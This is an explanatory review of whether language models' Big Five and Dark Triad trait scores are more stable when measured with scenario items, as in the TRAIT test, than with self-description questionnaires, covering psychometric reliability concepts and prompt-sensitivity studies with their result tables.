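# How stable are language models' trait scores when the test uses scenarios instead of self-descriptions?

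## What scenario-based trait scores are and what it means for them to be reliable

Researchers give personality tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe how a model tends to answer and to compare models. Most use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and many of these cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the test produces a trait score, a number for how far the model's answers lean towards one pole, such as extraversion rather than introversion.

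Trait questionnaires usually consist of self-description items, which are abstract statements such as "I am talkative" that the respondent rates or accepts. Some newer tests instead use scenario items, each of which contains a concrete situation, a question about what to do, and several possible actions. Several authors claim that scenarios give more reliable scores when the respondent is a language model. The claim is hard to check, partly because "reliable" has several meanings and psychologists developed those meanings for populations of people.

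### One trait, two kinds of item

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of both kinds of item for openness. The self-description item comes from the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire for people. The model reads "You are original and come up with new ideas" and picks one of five answers, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Other questionnaires use answers from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree" but are scored the same way.

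The scenario item comes from TRAIT, a test by Lee and colleagues. Someone at a country fair with craft stalls, food and live music asks how to make the most of it. The model can recommend talking to the artists, going first to the popular food stalls, joining a craft workshop, or staying with the bands on the main stage. Talking to the artists and joining the workshop are the High options, which show high openness, and the other two are the Low options.

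To score the questionnaire, researchers count "Very Accurate" as 5 and "Very Inaccurate" as 1, reverse the scale for statements that describe the opposite pole, and take the mean. They then subtract 1 and divide by 4 to convert the mean to a scale from 0 to 100%, so a mean of 4.2 becomes 80%. In TRAIT, a scenario test, the score is instead the percentage of a trait's 1,000 scenarios in which the model preferred a High option. GPT-4's extraversion score of about 35 means it favoured the more extraverted option in roughly 350 of 1,000 scenarios.

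The same score can mean different things on the two tests. A model that rates every openness statement "Moderately Accurate" scores 75 on the questionnaire, but a model with an equally mild preference for a High option in every scenario scores 100 on the scenario test, because each preference counts the same however strong it is.

Scenarios can be based on questionnaire statements. Lee and colleagues started with statements such as "I'm outgoing and sociable" and had GPT-4 write narrower descriptions, such as a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. GPT-4 then wrote five scenarios for each description. The statement or description that a scenario is based on is its source item. A test made of scenario items is a situational judgment test (SJT), a format employers developed to select staff.

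### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability. One is test-retest reliability, which is high when the same test gives similar scores on a second occasion. For example, a person who scores 70 for extraversion in March should score near 70 in May. The nearest equivalent for a language model is run-to-run stability, which is how closely its scores agree when researchers run the identical test again.

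Parallel-forms reliability concerns versions of a test that differ in wording or layout but not in meaning. If a model accepts "I am talkative" and rejects "I talk a lot", the two forms disagree. Studies of language models usually report such disagreement as a share of items, so that a lower figure is better:

- Option-order sensitivity is the share of items whose answer changes when the options are rearranged.
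- Paraphrase sensitivity is the share whose answer changes when the item is reworded with the same meaning.
- Template sensitivity is the share whose answer is not the same under all the instruction wordings tried.

Internal consistency is how closely items meant to measure the same trait agree with one another. For example, people who pick the craft workshop at the fair should also tend to order the unfamiliar dish in a restaurant scenario.

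The sensitivities measure how many individual answers change, whereas the classical coefficients for people mostly compare scores. Suppose that reordering the options changes 20 of 100 answers from High to Low and another 20 from Low to High. Option-order sensitivity is 40%, but the trait score doesn't change. If only the 20 answers that went from High to Low change, the sensitivity is 20% and the score falls by 20 points.

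Reliability is different from validity, which is whether a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Lin illustrates the difference with a thermometer. One that reads 98.6, 103.2 and then 95.1 °F for the same healthy person is unreliable, so it can't be used to detect a fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water is reliable but not valid, because it always gives the same maximum reading, which is a poor measure of the water's temperature. Reliability also limits how much validity a study can demonstrate, since a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63.

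It is unclear whether language models have personality traits to measure. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five literature on models with six characteristics of a personality trait, including stability over time and consistency across situations, and concluded that models do not fully meet any of them. Lee and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by defining personality as an observable pattern in what a model writes, without implying an inner cause. Even under that definition, a pattern that disappears when the answer options are shuffled would hardly count as personality.

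### Cronbach's alpha and the single respondent

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − S / T)

where S is the sum of the variances of the separate items across respondents, and T is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items have nothing in common, T equals S and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out, T outgrows S, and alpha rises towards 1.

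If a test has five items, each with variance 1, and any two items have a correlation of 0.3, then S is 5, T is 5 + 20 × 0.3 = 11, and alpha is 0.68. With twenty such items, alpha is 0.90, even though the individual items are no better. Length alone raises alpha, which matters when comparing a test of 44 items with one of 8,000.

Every variance in the formula is a variance between respondents. A model that gives the same answers each time supplies only one row of data, so S and T are both zero and alpha is undefined. Running the model many times with random sampling does not solve this, because the runs differ only by sampling noise. If each item gets a fresh conversation, the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the others, so T roughly equals S and alpha is near 0, even for a model that leans the same way on every item. Lin warns more generally against analysing 1,000 outputs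 of one model as if they were 1,000 independent participants, because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

Researchers can get variance in other ways, such as pooling different models or telling one model to play many characters. Alpha then measures how well the items distinguish members of that population, not how consistent any one model is, and the choice of population can inflate it. When Lee and colleagues instructed models to display particular traits, machiavellianism and narcissism correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.25 in the human data they cite, and they suspect that the explicit instructions caused the difference. Items within one trait presumably rise together for the same reason, since an instruction to be an extravert more or less determines the answer to every extraversion item.

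### A language model as respondent

A language model can give different answers to the same item. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, the software then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are, and at temperature 0 decoding is greedy.

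The decoding method can change a trait score substantially. If a model gives 70% probability to the High answer and 30% to the Low answer on each of 1,000 scenarios, its trait score is 100 on every run with greedy decoding and about 70 with sampling at temperature 1. Two sampled runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the scenarios, but the score varies little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With ten scenarios instead of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 14 points.

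The 42% is the chance disagreement for a model with a 70% lean. Chance disagreement is how often two sets of answers would differ if they were independent but leaned the same way overall. For answers that are either High or Low, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of High. A paraphrase sensitivity of 42% in this model would mean that its overall lean stayed the same after rewording, but its individual answers matched no more often than chance. At a 90% lean, chance disagreement is only 18%, so a strongly one-sided model shows low sensitivity almost regardless of how consistent its individual answers are.

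Lin observes that temperature 0 gives near-perfect test-retest consistency but may also be the setting least like ordinary use. A perfect retest figure at temperature 0 therefore mostly reflects the software setting.

Researchers also have to decide how to read the model's answer. In token-probability scoring, they compare the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D immediately after the question and take the most probable. In generated-text scoring, they let the model write and then search the text for a label or the wording of an option. Lee and colleagues used token probabilities for the trait scores. They presented each scenario in two arrangements, with High options at A and C and then at B and D, and averaged each option's probability over the two. For example, an option with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4. This averaging is sensible because it cancels some of the effect of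 position before scoring, but it also makes the published scores steadier than single answers would be.

Token-probability scoring always returns an answer, because one of the four labels must have the highest probability, but generated text may not contain one. Asked to rate "You are talkative", the model Mistral-7B-instruct replied that it had no personal preferences or emotions. Lee and colleagues measured the refusal rate, the share of items on which a model declines to choose, by searching the generated text for an option and, if they found none, for stock phrases such as "As an AI". The same model can have a complete set of trait scores when scored by token probabilities and large gaps when scored from generated text.

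Labels and positions also affect the answers. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, one label or one position whatever the item says. Lin cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which no level of extraversion explains. Such a bias can make scores look reliable. If "Very Accurate" always comes first and most statements describe the High pole, a model that always picks the first answer gets the same high score on every run. Whether a test can expose this depends on its response orthogonality, the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias favour opposite answers.

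A model's answers to different items may also agree because it took the whole test in one conversation, where its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Lin points out that a model may give an arbitrary first reply and then stay consistent with it because of the pressure to produce coherent text, even if it has no stable tendency.

### The claim for scenarios

Lee and colleagues make the claim directly. They hold that self-assessment questionnaires lack reliability and validity for language models, and that detailed scenarios do better. In their measurements TRAIT had the best average, though not the best figure on every kind of sensitivity. They offer two explanations, both as conjectures. A self-description asks the respondent to introspect, and they suspect that this is why models so often refuse. A rating scale also asks the respondent to project an inner state onto five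 points, and they suspect that models do this erratically because small changes of context sway them. A scenario requires neither. In TRAIT a user typically asks what to do, so the model only has to give advice, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. (Whether advice to somebody else reveals the adviser's own openness is a question of validity, and not a small one.)

Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, likewise call scenario-based testing a more reliable alternative to self-report. Their test puts models in the role of police officers and offers six actions per scenario, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality framework that adds honesty-humility to the Big Five traits. They cite Choi and colleagues, who found that generic questionnaire items gave misleading profiles compared with questions set in realistic user queries, and Han and colleagues, who suggest that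 models may have memorised well-known inventories from their training data.

These arguments support different conclusions. Misleading profiles and memorisation are both failures of validity, but memorisation might even make a questionnaire more reliable. Lin notes that models can show high internal consistency on familiar inventories and can lose it when the wording changes. The argument about projection onto a scale concerns the answer format, not concreteness. Abstract statements can have yes-or-no answers, as in Anthropic-Eval, a set of 8,000 such questions that Lee and colleagues included in their comparison, and a scenario could end in a five-point scale. TRAIT and the Big Five Inventory differ in concreteness, answer format and number of items, so a difference between their results could come from any of these.

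### Situational judgment tests in people

Studies of people give little reason to expect scenarios to produce more reliable scores than self-descriptions. *A Meta-Analytical Multilevel Reliability Generalization of Situational Judgment Tests (SJTs)* (2016) combined alphas from many studies and found that the reliability of SJT scores is typically rather low, below the levels recommended for high-stakes decisions. *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission*, which used both formats, reports alphas of 0.63 and 0.70 for SJTs of agency and communion (roughly, assertiveness and warmth), against 0.84 and 0.82 for personality scales of the same traits. Lin reports retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a current self-report questionnaire. The meta-analysis concerned alpha, so it does not show how SJTs compare on retest reliability.

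Alpha is low partly because the scenarios employers and medical schools use mix several traits with knowledge. Reporting a colleague's mistake, for example, may take conscientiousness, some disagreeableness, and knowledge of the rules. Two people can choose it for different reasons and then answer the next item differently, so the correlations between items stay small. If the average correlation in the twenty-item example above were 0.1 instead of 0.3, alpha would drop from 0.90 to 0.69. *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement* gives this mixture as the reason internal consistency is hard to measure in SJTs, and reports alphas from 0.19 to 0.84 across groups of students taking its own test.

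The personnel research organisation HumRRO therefore calls alpha inappropriate for SJTs that measure several dimensions. Its *Evidence and experience based best practices situational judgment tests* recommends splitting the test into two balanced halves, correlating the half-scores, and correcting the correlation r for the halved length with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.67 for the whole test. Each half can include any number of traits, provided that both contain the same mixture.

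Whetzel and McDaniel (2009), in a review of research on SJTs, stress that a selection method is distinct from the constructs it measures. An SJT is a method, and its items need not each measure several traits. Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, built one for dependability alone, though they described SJTs of personality as still rare. Each TRAIT item also measures a single trait, since all four options of a scenario show more or less of it. Every item in the police-officer test sets six traits against one another, so alpha suits that test poorly. Measuring one dimension does not by itself make an SJT as reliable as self-report, however. For example, the agency and communion tests in the medical admission study each measured one dimension, and both were less reliable than the questionnaires.

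## Self-description questionnaires under rewording and reordering

In 2023 three groups of researchers tested how much a language model's questionnaire scores depend on details of presentation such as instruction wording or answer order. Two judged the questionnaires unreliable, and the third judged them satisfactory. Researchers have since repeated the tests on newer models and still disagree. Scenario-based tests are supposed to improve on these results.

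### Three instructions for one questionnaire

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, giving each model three instructions that other researchers had used on language models. Their questionnaire was the IPIP-300, a public set of 300 statements such as "I am the life of the party", with 60 for each Big Five trait.

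The lettered instruction offers five options, from "Very Accurate" at A to "Very Inaccurate" at E. The numbered instruction puts the statement after a list that runs from "Very much like me" at 1 to "Not like me at all" at 5. The bare-scale instruction has no list and only asks for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". The researchers also reversed the order of the answers, or the direction of the scale, in each instruction. They set the temperature to 0.01, so random sampling explains almost none of the differences between ChatGPT's scores:

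| Trait | Lettered | Lettered, reversed | Numbered | Numbered, reversed | Bare scale | Bare scale, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 4.05 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 4.02 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.93 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

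Openness falls from 4.48 with the lettered options to 2.57 with the bare scale, or from 87% to 39% of the scale's range. Reversing the bare scale raises it to 3.60. The traits also move together. ChatGPT scores as both very open and very neurotic with the lettered options, but slightly below the midpoint on every trait with the bare scale. This looks more like a single shift in which end of the scale ChatGPT favours than like changes in five separate traits.

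The Llama 2 models' scores also changed, some much more than others. Reversing the bare scale raised the smallest model's extraversion from 2.37 to 4.70, while reversing the lettered options raised the largest model's openness only from 4.29 to 4.40. Gupta and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each model, half comparing two instructions and half comparing an original order with its reverse. They found significant differences in 29 tests for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. They contrast this with studies showing that people's personality scores do not depend on the order of the options, and recommend against using such questionnaires on language models.

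The three instructions mean roughly the same thing, but they differ in their labels, the names of the answers, the position of the statement, and whether they describe every answer. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of instruction matters a great deal, but not which of these details is responsible.

### Changed labels and negated statements

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made smaller changes, one at a time. They collected 693 statements from 39 questionnaires on personality, values and beliefs, and asked 17 models whether they agreed, yes or no. Even trivial changes, such as an extra space or "Response:" instead of "Answer:", had an effect. With a single space after the final colon, Falcon-7B stopped giving valid answers altogether. GPT-4 was much more stable, though its answers still changed on 5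 to 12% of the statements, depending on the format.

They then changed the content of the question for the 15 models that usually gave valid answers. Asking for "No" or "Yes" instead of "Yes" or "No" changed fewer than 30% of the answers in most models. Most also gave fairly consistent answers when the labels became "True" and "False". The models were much less consistent when a statement was negated. A model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite, but 10 of the 15 switched their answer only about half the time or less, no better than guessing.

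Negating statements can reveal a response bias that reordering does not, since a model that answers yes to everything also answers yes to every negated statement. Shu and colleagues suspect a similar bias in one small model, BLOOMZ-1B1, because its answers barely changed with the labels and did not change as they should have under negation. Only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL reached 60% consistency on all four checks: order, labels, negation with a word such as "not", and negation by rephrasing. The researchers chose the 60% threshold by inspection, so the exact number of models that passed means little.

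All the models did worse on rephrased negations than on negations with "not", perhaps because a rephrased opposite is rarely exact. For example, a moderately sociable person could reasonably reject both "I am talkative" and "I am a quiet person".

### A favourable verdict from 2,500 settings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, varied more features than either of these groups and came to the opposite conclusion. They gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5 in all 2,500 combinations of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label, and two scale directions. They also shuffled the items and presented 17 to 27 at a time.

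Across these settings, the standard deviations of the five trait scores were between 0.3 and 0.4 on the five-point scale. Only 77 settings, about 3%, produced outlying profiles. Nearly all of these combined numerical labels, a descending scale and either Arabic or Chinese, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had trouble matching each number to its description in those languages. When the researchers compared the average for each instruction, wording, language, label or direction with the average for the rest, only 7 of 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points. They also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found little change, even though OpenAI updated the model during that time.

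Huang and colleagues call this reliability satisfactory, mainly because human scores vary more, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. But those figures measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's score changes. Retest reliability allows a fairer comparison. If the standard deviation between people is 0.7 and the retest reliability is 0.8, roughly the value for a current version of the inventory, one person's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1 − 0.8) = 0.31. By this standard, GPT-3.5 was about as stable across 2,500 settings as a person is across several weeks.

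A standard deviation of 0.3 is small enough to show that GPT-3.5 scores higher on agreeableness (about 4.2) than on neuroticism (about 2.3), but it is a much bigger problem when comparing models. If the true scores of different models also had a standard deviation of 0.3, half of the observed variance between single measurements would be due to the settings, and the reliability would be only 0.5.

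The averages can also hide the effects of combining settings. A descending scale made little difference on average, but almost every outlier used one. Researchers who publish a trait score usually use one combination of settings, so their result is one of the 2,500 and could be an outlier.

Huang and colleagues included versions of all three instructions from the earlier experiment and still found much smaller effects. They attribute this to using averages, whereas Gupta and colleagues chose the most common answer from five or ten samples. This explanation seems wrong, because Gupta and colleagues ran the models near temperature 0 and mentioned repeated sampling only as an alternative that would lead to the same answer. A more likely reason is that Huang and colleagues added a description of every answer to the bare-scale instruction, which had produced the lowest scores in ChatGPT. They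 also presented many items together, so the model could use its earlier answers as a guide to the scale.

### Newer models

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, a paper accepted for AAAI 2026. They collected more than two million responses from models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The abstract counts 25 models, but the methods section lists 29, six of which took part only in the reasoning experiment. The models rated 71 statements from 1 to 5: all 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 on machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

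The researchers mainly varied the order of the questions. For each of 250 random orders, each model answered the statements one by one in a single conversation at temperature 0. Larger models' answers to each statement varied less across orders, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. An earlier workshop paper, *LLMs and Personalities*, also reports substantial variability from question order, on both the Big Five Inventory and another personality questionnaire.

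Tosato and colleagues warn that the greater stability of larger models may be partly an artefact of their more extreme scores. A model that rates itself 5 on most agreeableness items has little room to vary.

Several measures that might have stabilised the answers did not do so consistently:

- Reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before answering, increased the variation. The researchers suggest that the model produces a different justification on each run and so arrives at a different rating. They ran this comparison at temperature 0.6, though, and a long chain of sampled words offers many more chances to diverge than a single sampled digit does.
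- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters more variable and larger ones less so.
- Personas had mixed effects. An instruction to answer as a Buddhist monk reduced the variation, while a persona with schizophrenia increased it.

The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement with the help of another model and checked them by hand. Among the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added to the variation from reordering, but among smaller models it made no significant difference. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with four pairs, so they presumably counted each statement as a separate observation to get their p-value of less than 0.01 for the larger models. That result is therefore weak evidence about large models in general.

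Studies that repeat the same test have mostly found more stable scores. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports minimal variance over five measurements under neutral conditions. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with an assigned persona changed their self-ratings by at most 0.2 points on average between the 6th and the 18th turn of a conversation, although observer ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points. These results mostly concern variation between runs and drift during a conversation, so rewording could still have large effects. They conflict with *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which found high volatility in repeated measurements.

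### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Instability also appears outside personality questionnaires. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The models rated statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", each in a separate prompt so that question order could not affect the ratings. The researchers then reworded the statements, reversed the answer options, or replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark.

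They also gave the original and reworded statements to 144 people in the United States, a comparison that most studies of language models lack. People also changed some of their answers after rewording, and most of the models were within the human range, so the researchers judged the models' reliability under rewording acceptable. They expected no change when the answer options were reversed, because earlier research had found that reversal has little effect on people, but most models changed many of their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

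Yet the two changes altered about the same number of answers. Averaged over the 17 models and three tests, paraphrase sensitivity was 39% and option-order sensitivity was 38%. The verdicts differ because the rewording check was more lenient. A model passed it unless it was an outlier among people, but could pass the reversal check only by repeating nearly every answer exactly, which people don't do even when they retake an identical questionnaire. The models also ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even if the test had not. The punctuation change gives a rough idea of how many, since most models kept at least 75% of their answers under it.

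Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest and strongest models in the experiment, changed 30 to 38% of its answers after rewording and 14 to 38% after reversal. These results give no sign that the effects had nearly vanished by 2025, though Gemini 2.5 Pro has since been superseded and current models may do better.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with these measures. In the sexism and racism tests the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. Making the scores more stable would not fix this mismatch between scores and behaviour.

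### Individual answers and averages

Much of the disagreement about reliability comes from studies measuring different things. Shu et al. and Jung et al. count changed answers. Tosato et al. measure the variation in the answers to each statement, and Huang et al. measure the variation in trait scores, which are averages of the answers to eight to ten statements.

A standard deviation of 0.3 means something different for a single statement than for a trait score. A model that answers a statement with 4 in nine runs out of ten and with 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that statement. If all nine statements of a trait vary this much, the standard deviation of the trait score is 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 when they vary independently and 0.3 when they all move together. So the largest models' figure of just above 0.3 for single statements, which Tosato and colleagues describe as substantial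 instability, implies a trait score at least about as stable as the one Huang and colleagues call satisfactory. Huang and colleagues also made larger changes, including translation into nine other languages.

Averaging removes only the changes that cancel out. In the Gupta experiment, each of ChatGPT's trait scores was already an average of its answers to 60 statements, yet openness still moved by 1.9 points. If each answer had varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.06. The instruction must have pushed most of the answers in the same direction, and adding more statements of the same kind would not reduce that shift.

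Shuffled questions and small rewordings therefore affect a long questionnaire's score much less than changes to how the model uses the scale.

### Which problems scenarios could avoid

Most of these problems could occur in any multiple-choice test. Scenario items also have an instruction, labels, and options in some order, and their longer text leaves more to reword. For both statements and scenarios, question order matters only when a model takes the whole test in one conversation, rather than answering each item in a separate one.

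Some of the instability comes from the answer format, because reversing a rating scale changes what each number means. Yes-or-no statements and scenarios largely avoid this problem. Rating scales also make it easier for an answer to change. The Jung experiment counts a move from 4 to 5 as a changed answer, even though it barely affects the score, so sensitivity figures for five-point ratings aren't directly comparable with those for two or four options.

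Negation is more specific to self-description, because a statement like "I am talkative" has an opposite and a choice between four actions does not. Scenario tests therefore avoid the difficulty with negated statements, but they also lack one simple way to detect a model that agrees with everything.

Abstract wording may itself make answers less stable. "I am talkative" does not specify when or with whom, so two paraphrases might suggest different situations and lead to different answers. None of these experiments isolates that effect, because none compares an abstract statement with a concrete version in the same answer format. Tosato and colleagues came closest when they rewrote statements that make little sense for a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so the poor fit of human questionnaires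 is not the main cause of the instability. But the new statements are just as abstract as the old ones, so the experiment did not test the effect of concrete wording.

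## The TRAIT comparison: reordered options, changed instructions and paraphrases

The claim that scenarios give more reliable scores rests largely on one experiment. Lee and colleagues gave eight language models their scenario test, TRAIT, and four self-description tests, and reordered the options, changed the instructions and paraphrased the items. On average, TRAIT was the least sensitive to these changes. But most of its advantage is over questionnaires with five-point scales, and most of that advantage comes from reordering the options. On the Big Five, TRAIT is on average only half a percentage point less sensitive than abstract statements with yes-or-no answers.

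### From 71 statements to 8,000 scenarios

TRAIT began with 71 questionnaire statements, 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 27 from the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these statements into 1,600 narrower descriptions, 200 for each of the eight traits.

Lee and colleagues turned the descriptions into concrete situations using ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million entries about everyday events and what people tend to do after them. In one entry, for example, a person who has argued with someone may want to avoid them. For each description, they drew 20 events at random. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a situation and a question around each, which gave 8,000 scenarios, 1,000 per trait.

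GPT-4 also wrote the four options for each scenario. Each option had to be a recommendation of fewer than 15 words. Two had to be plausible for someone high in the trait and two for someone low in it. Two graduate students with psychology degrees then judged whether options from a sample of 200 items were High or Low. They matched the intended key 97.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The keys therefore seem clear, which matters because every sensitivity figure for TRAIT depends on whether an answer counts as High or Low.

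### How the researchers measured sensitivity

Three of the comparison tests use rating scales: the BFI, the SD-3 and a 300-statement questionnaire from the IPIP. The fourth, Anthropic-Eval, contains 8,000 statements written by a language model, and the respondent answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. One openness statement, for example, is that unorthodox ideas are worth considering because they can lead to valuable insights.

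Anthropic-Eval is the most informative test to compare with TRAIT. Both have 8,000 machine-written items, and each answer counts for or against the trait. Anthropic-Eval's items are abstract, so comparing it with TRAIT comes closer to isolating the effect of concreteness than comparing the BFI with TRAIT does. It still doesn't fully isolate that effect, because TRAIT also offers four options instead of two and asks for advice instead of a self-description.

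All three sensitivities have the same form. For a test of n items,

sensitivity = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the model gives the same answer to item i in every version compared and 0 if it does not. Template sensitivity compares three versions, one for each instruction, and the other two sensitivities compare two. For option order, TRAIT's second version swaps the positions of the High and Low options.

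TRAIT treats two answers as the same if they are at the same level, so moving from one High option to the other doesn't count as a change. This standard is much easier to meet than repeating the exact option. Two random respondents agree on 50% of the items if only the level counts. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses TRAIT to measure how similar two models are, counts exact options and gives a random agreement rate of about 24.9%.

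The eight models were GPT-3.5 and seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama 3, Tulu 2, Gemma and OLMo families. All date from 2023 or 2024. These are the average sensitivities in per cent, with 95% margins:

| Traits | Test | Answers | Template | Option order | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | BFI | five-point scale | 37.2 ± 5.1 | 62.0 ± 4.8 | 22.9 ± 4.4 | 40.7 |
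| Big Five | IPIP | five-point scale | 44.5 ± 2.0 | 62.3 ± 1.8 | 24.5 ± 1.7 | 43.8 |
| Big Five | Anthropic-Eval | yes or no | 27.2 ± 0.4 | 36.7 ± 0.5 | 27.1 ± 0.4 | 30.3 |
| Big Five | TRAIT | four actions | 31.6 ± 0.5 | 33.5 ± 0.5 | 24.5 ± 0.4 | 29.8 |
| Dark Triad | SD-3 | rating scale | 54.7 ± 6.6 | 66.5 ± 6.0 | 27.3 ± 5.8 | 49.5 |
| Dark Triad | Anthropic-Eval | yes or no | 33.9 ± 0.6 | 40.2 ± 0.6 | 32.4 ± 0.6 | 35.5 |
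| Dark Triad | TRAIT | four actions | 28.1 ± 0.6 | 28.2 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 0.5 | 24.4 |

On the Big Five, TRAIT's option-order sensitivity is almost 30 points lower than that of the five-point questionnaires, but its paraphrase sensitivity is no lower. Anthropic-Eval is less sensitive than TRAIT to changed instructions and slightly more sensitive to option order and paraphrasing. TRAIT outperforms Anthropic-Eval much more clearly on the Dark Triad.

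The margins are small, but they omit an important source of uncertainty, how much the result depends on which models took the test. The BFI's template figure has a margin of 5.05 points, exactly what a standard formula gives for 352 independent observations (44 items times eight models). The margins therefore reflect the number of items, and TRAIT's are narrow mainly because the test is long.

The models differ widely. With all eight traits pooled, TRAIT's option-order sensitivity is on average 6.5 points lower than Anthropic-Eval's. Treating the eight models as the sample gives a 95% margin of about 19 points on that difference, so another set of models could easily reverse it. TRAIT's advantage over the BFI is much more secure. It averages about 31 points, with a margin of 18, and appears in all eight models.

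### How much depends on the answer format

The five-point questionnaires used the same three instructions as the Gupta experiment: lettered options, numbered options, and a scale from 1 to 5 with no description of the middle answers. TRAIT and Anthropic-Eval also had a lettered and a numbered instruction, but their third version dropped the request to choose, leaving only the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer". The third instruction therefore removed much more information from the BFI than from TRAIT, whose options still appeared in full.

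Lee and colleagues report option-order sensitivity separately for each model and instruction. Averaged over the eight models, it comes to:

| Instruction | BFI | Anthropic-Eval | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered | 41% | 30% | 30% |
| Numbered | 64% | 33% | 20% |
| Third version | 81% | 51% | 45% |

(The TRAIT and Anthropic-Eval figures include the Dark Triad.) With lettered options, TRAIT and the yes-or-no statements are level, and the BFI is only about 12 points behind. Much of the BFI's poor overall figure comes from the other two instructions, especially the bare scale, where only one phrase in the instruction shows which end means agreement. This is a weakness of rating scales, not of abstract statements. A researcher who replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no answers could expect much of TRAIT's improvement in option-order sensitivity without writing any scenarios.

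TRAIT's own figures also vary with the instruction, from 20% to 45%. This range is wider than the gap between TRAIT and Anthropic-Eval under any one instruction.

The results for individual models make it harder to say which of those two tests is better:

| Model | Option order: TRAIT | Option order: Anthropic-Eval | Template: TRAIT | Template: Anthropic-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 29.3 | 13.3 |
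| Mistral-7B-instruct | 31.3 | 49.8 | 25.9 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B-sft | 42.4 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 28.8 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Tulu2-7B | 27.2 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Tulu2-7B-DPO | 22.7 | 40.2 | 26.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 50.3 | 10.2 | 39.4 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-7B-sft | 29.9 | 46.0 | 40.4 | 28.5 |

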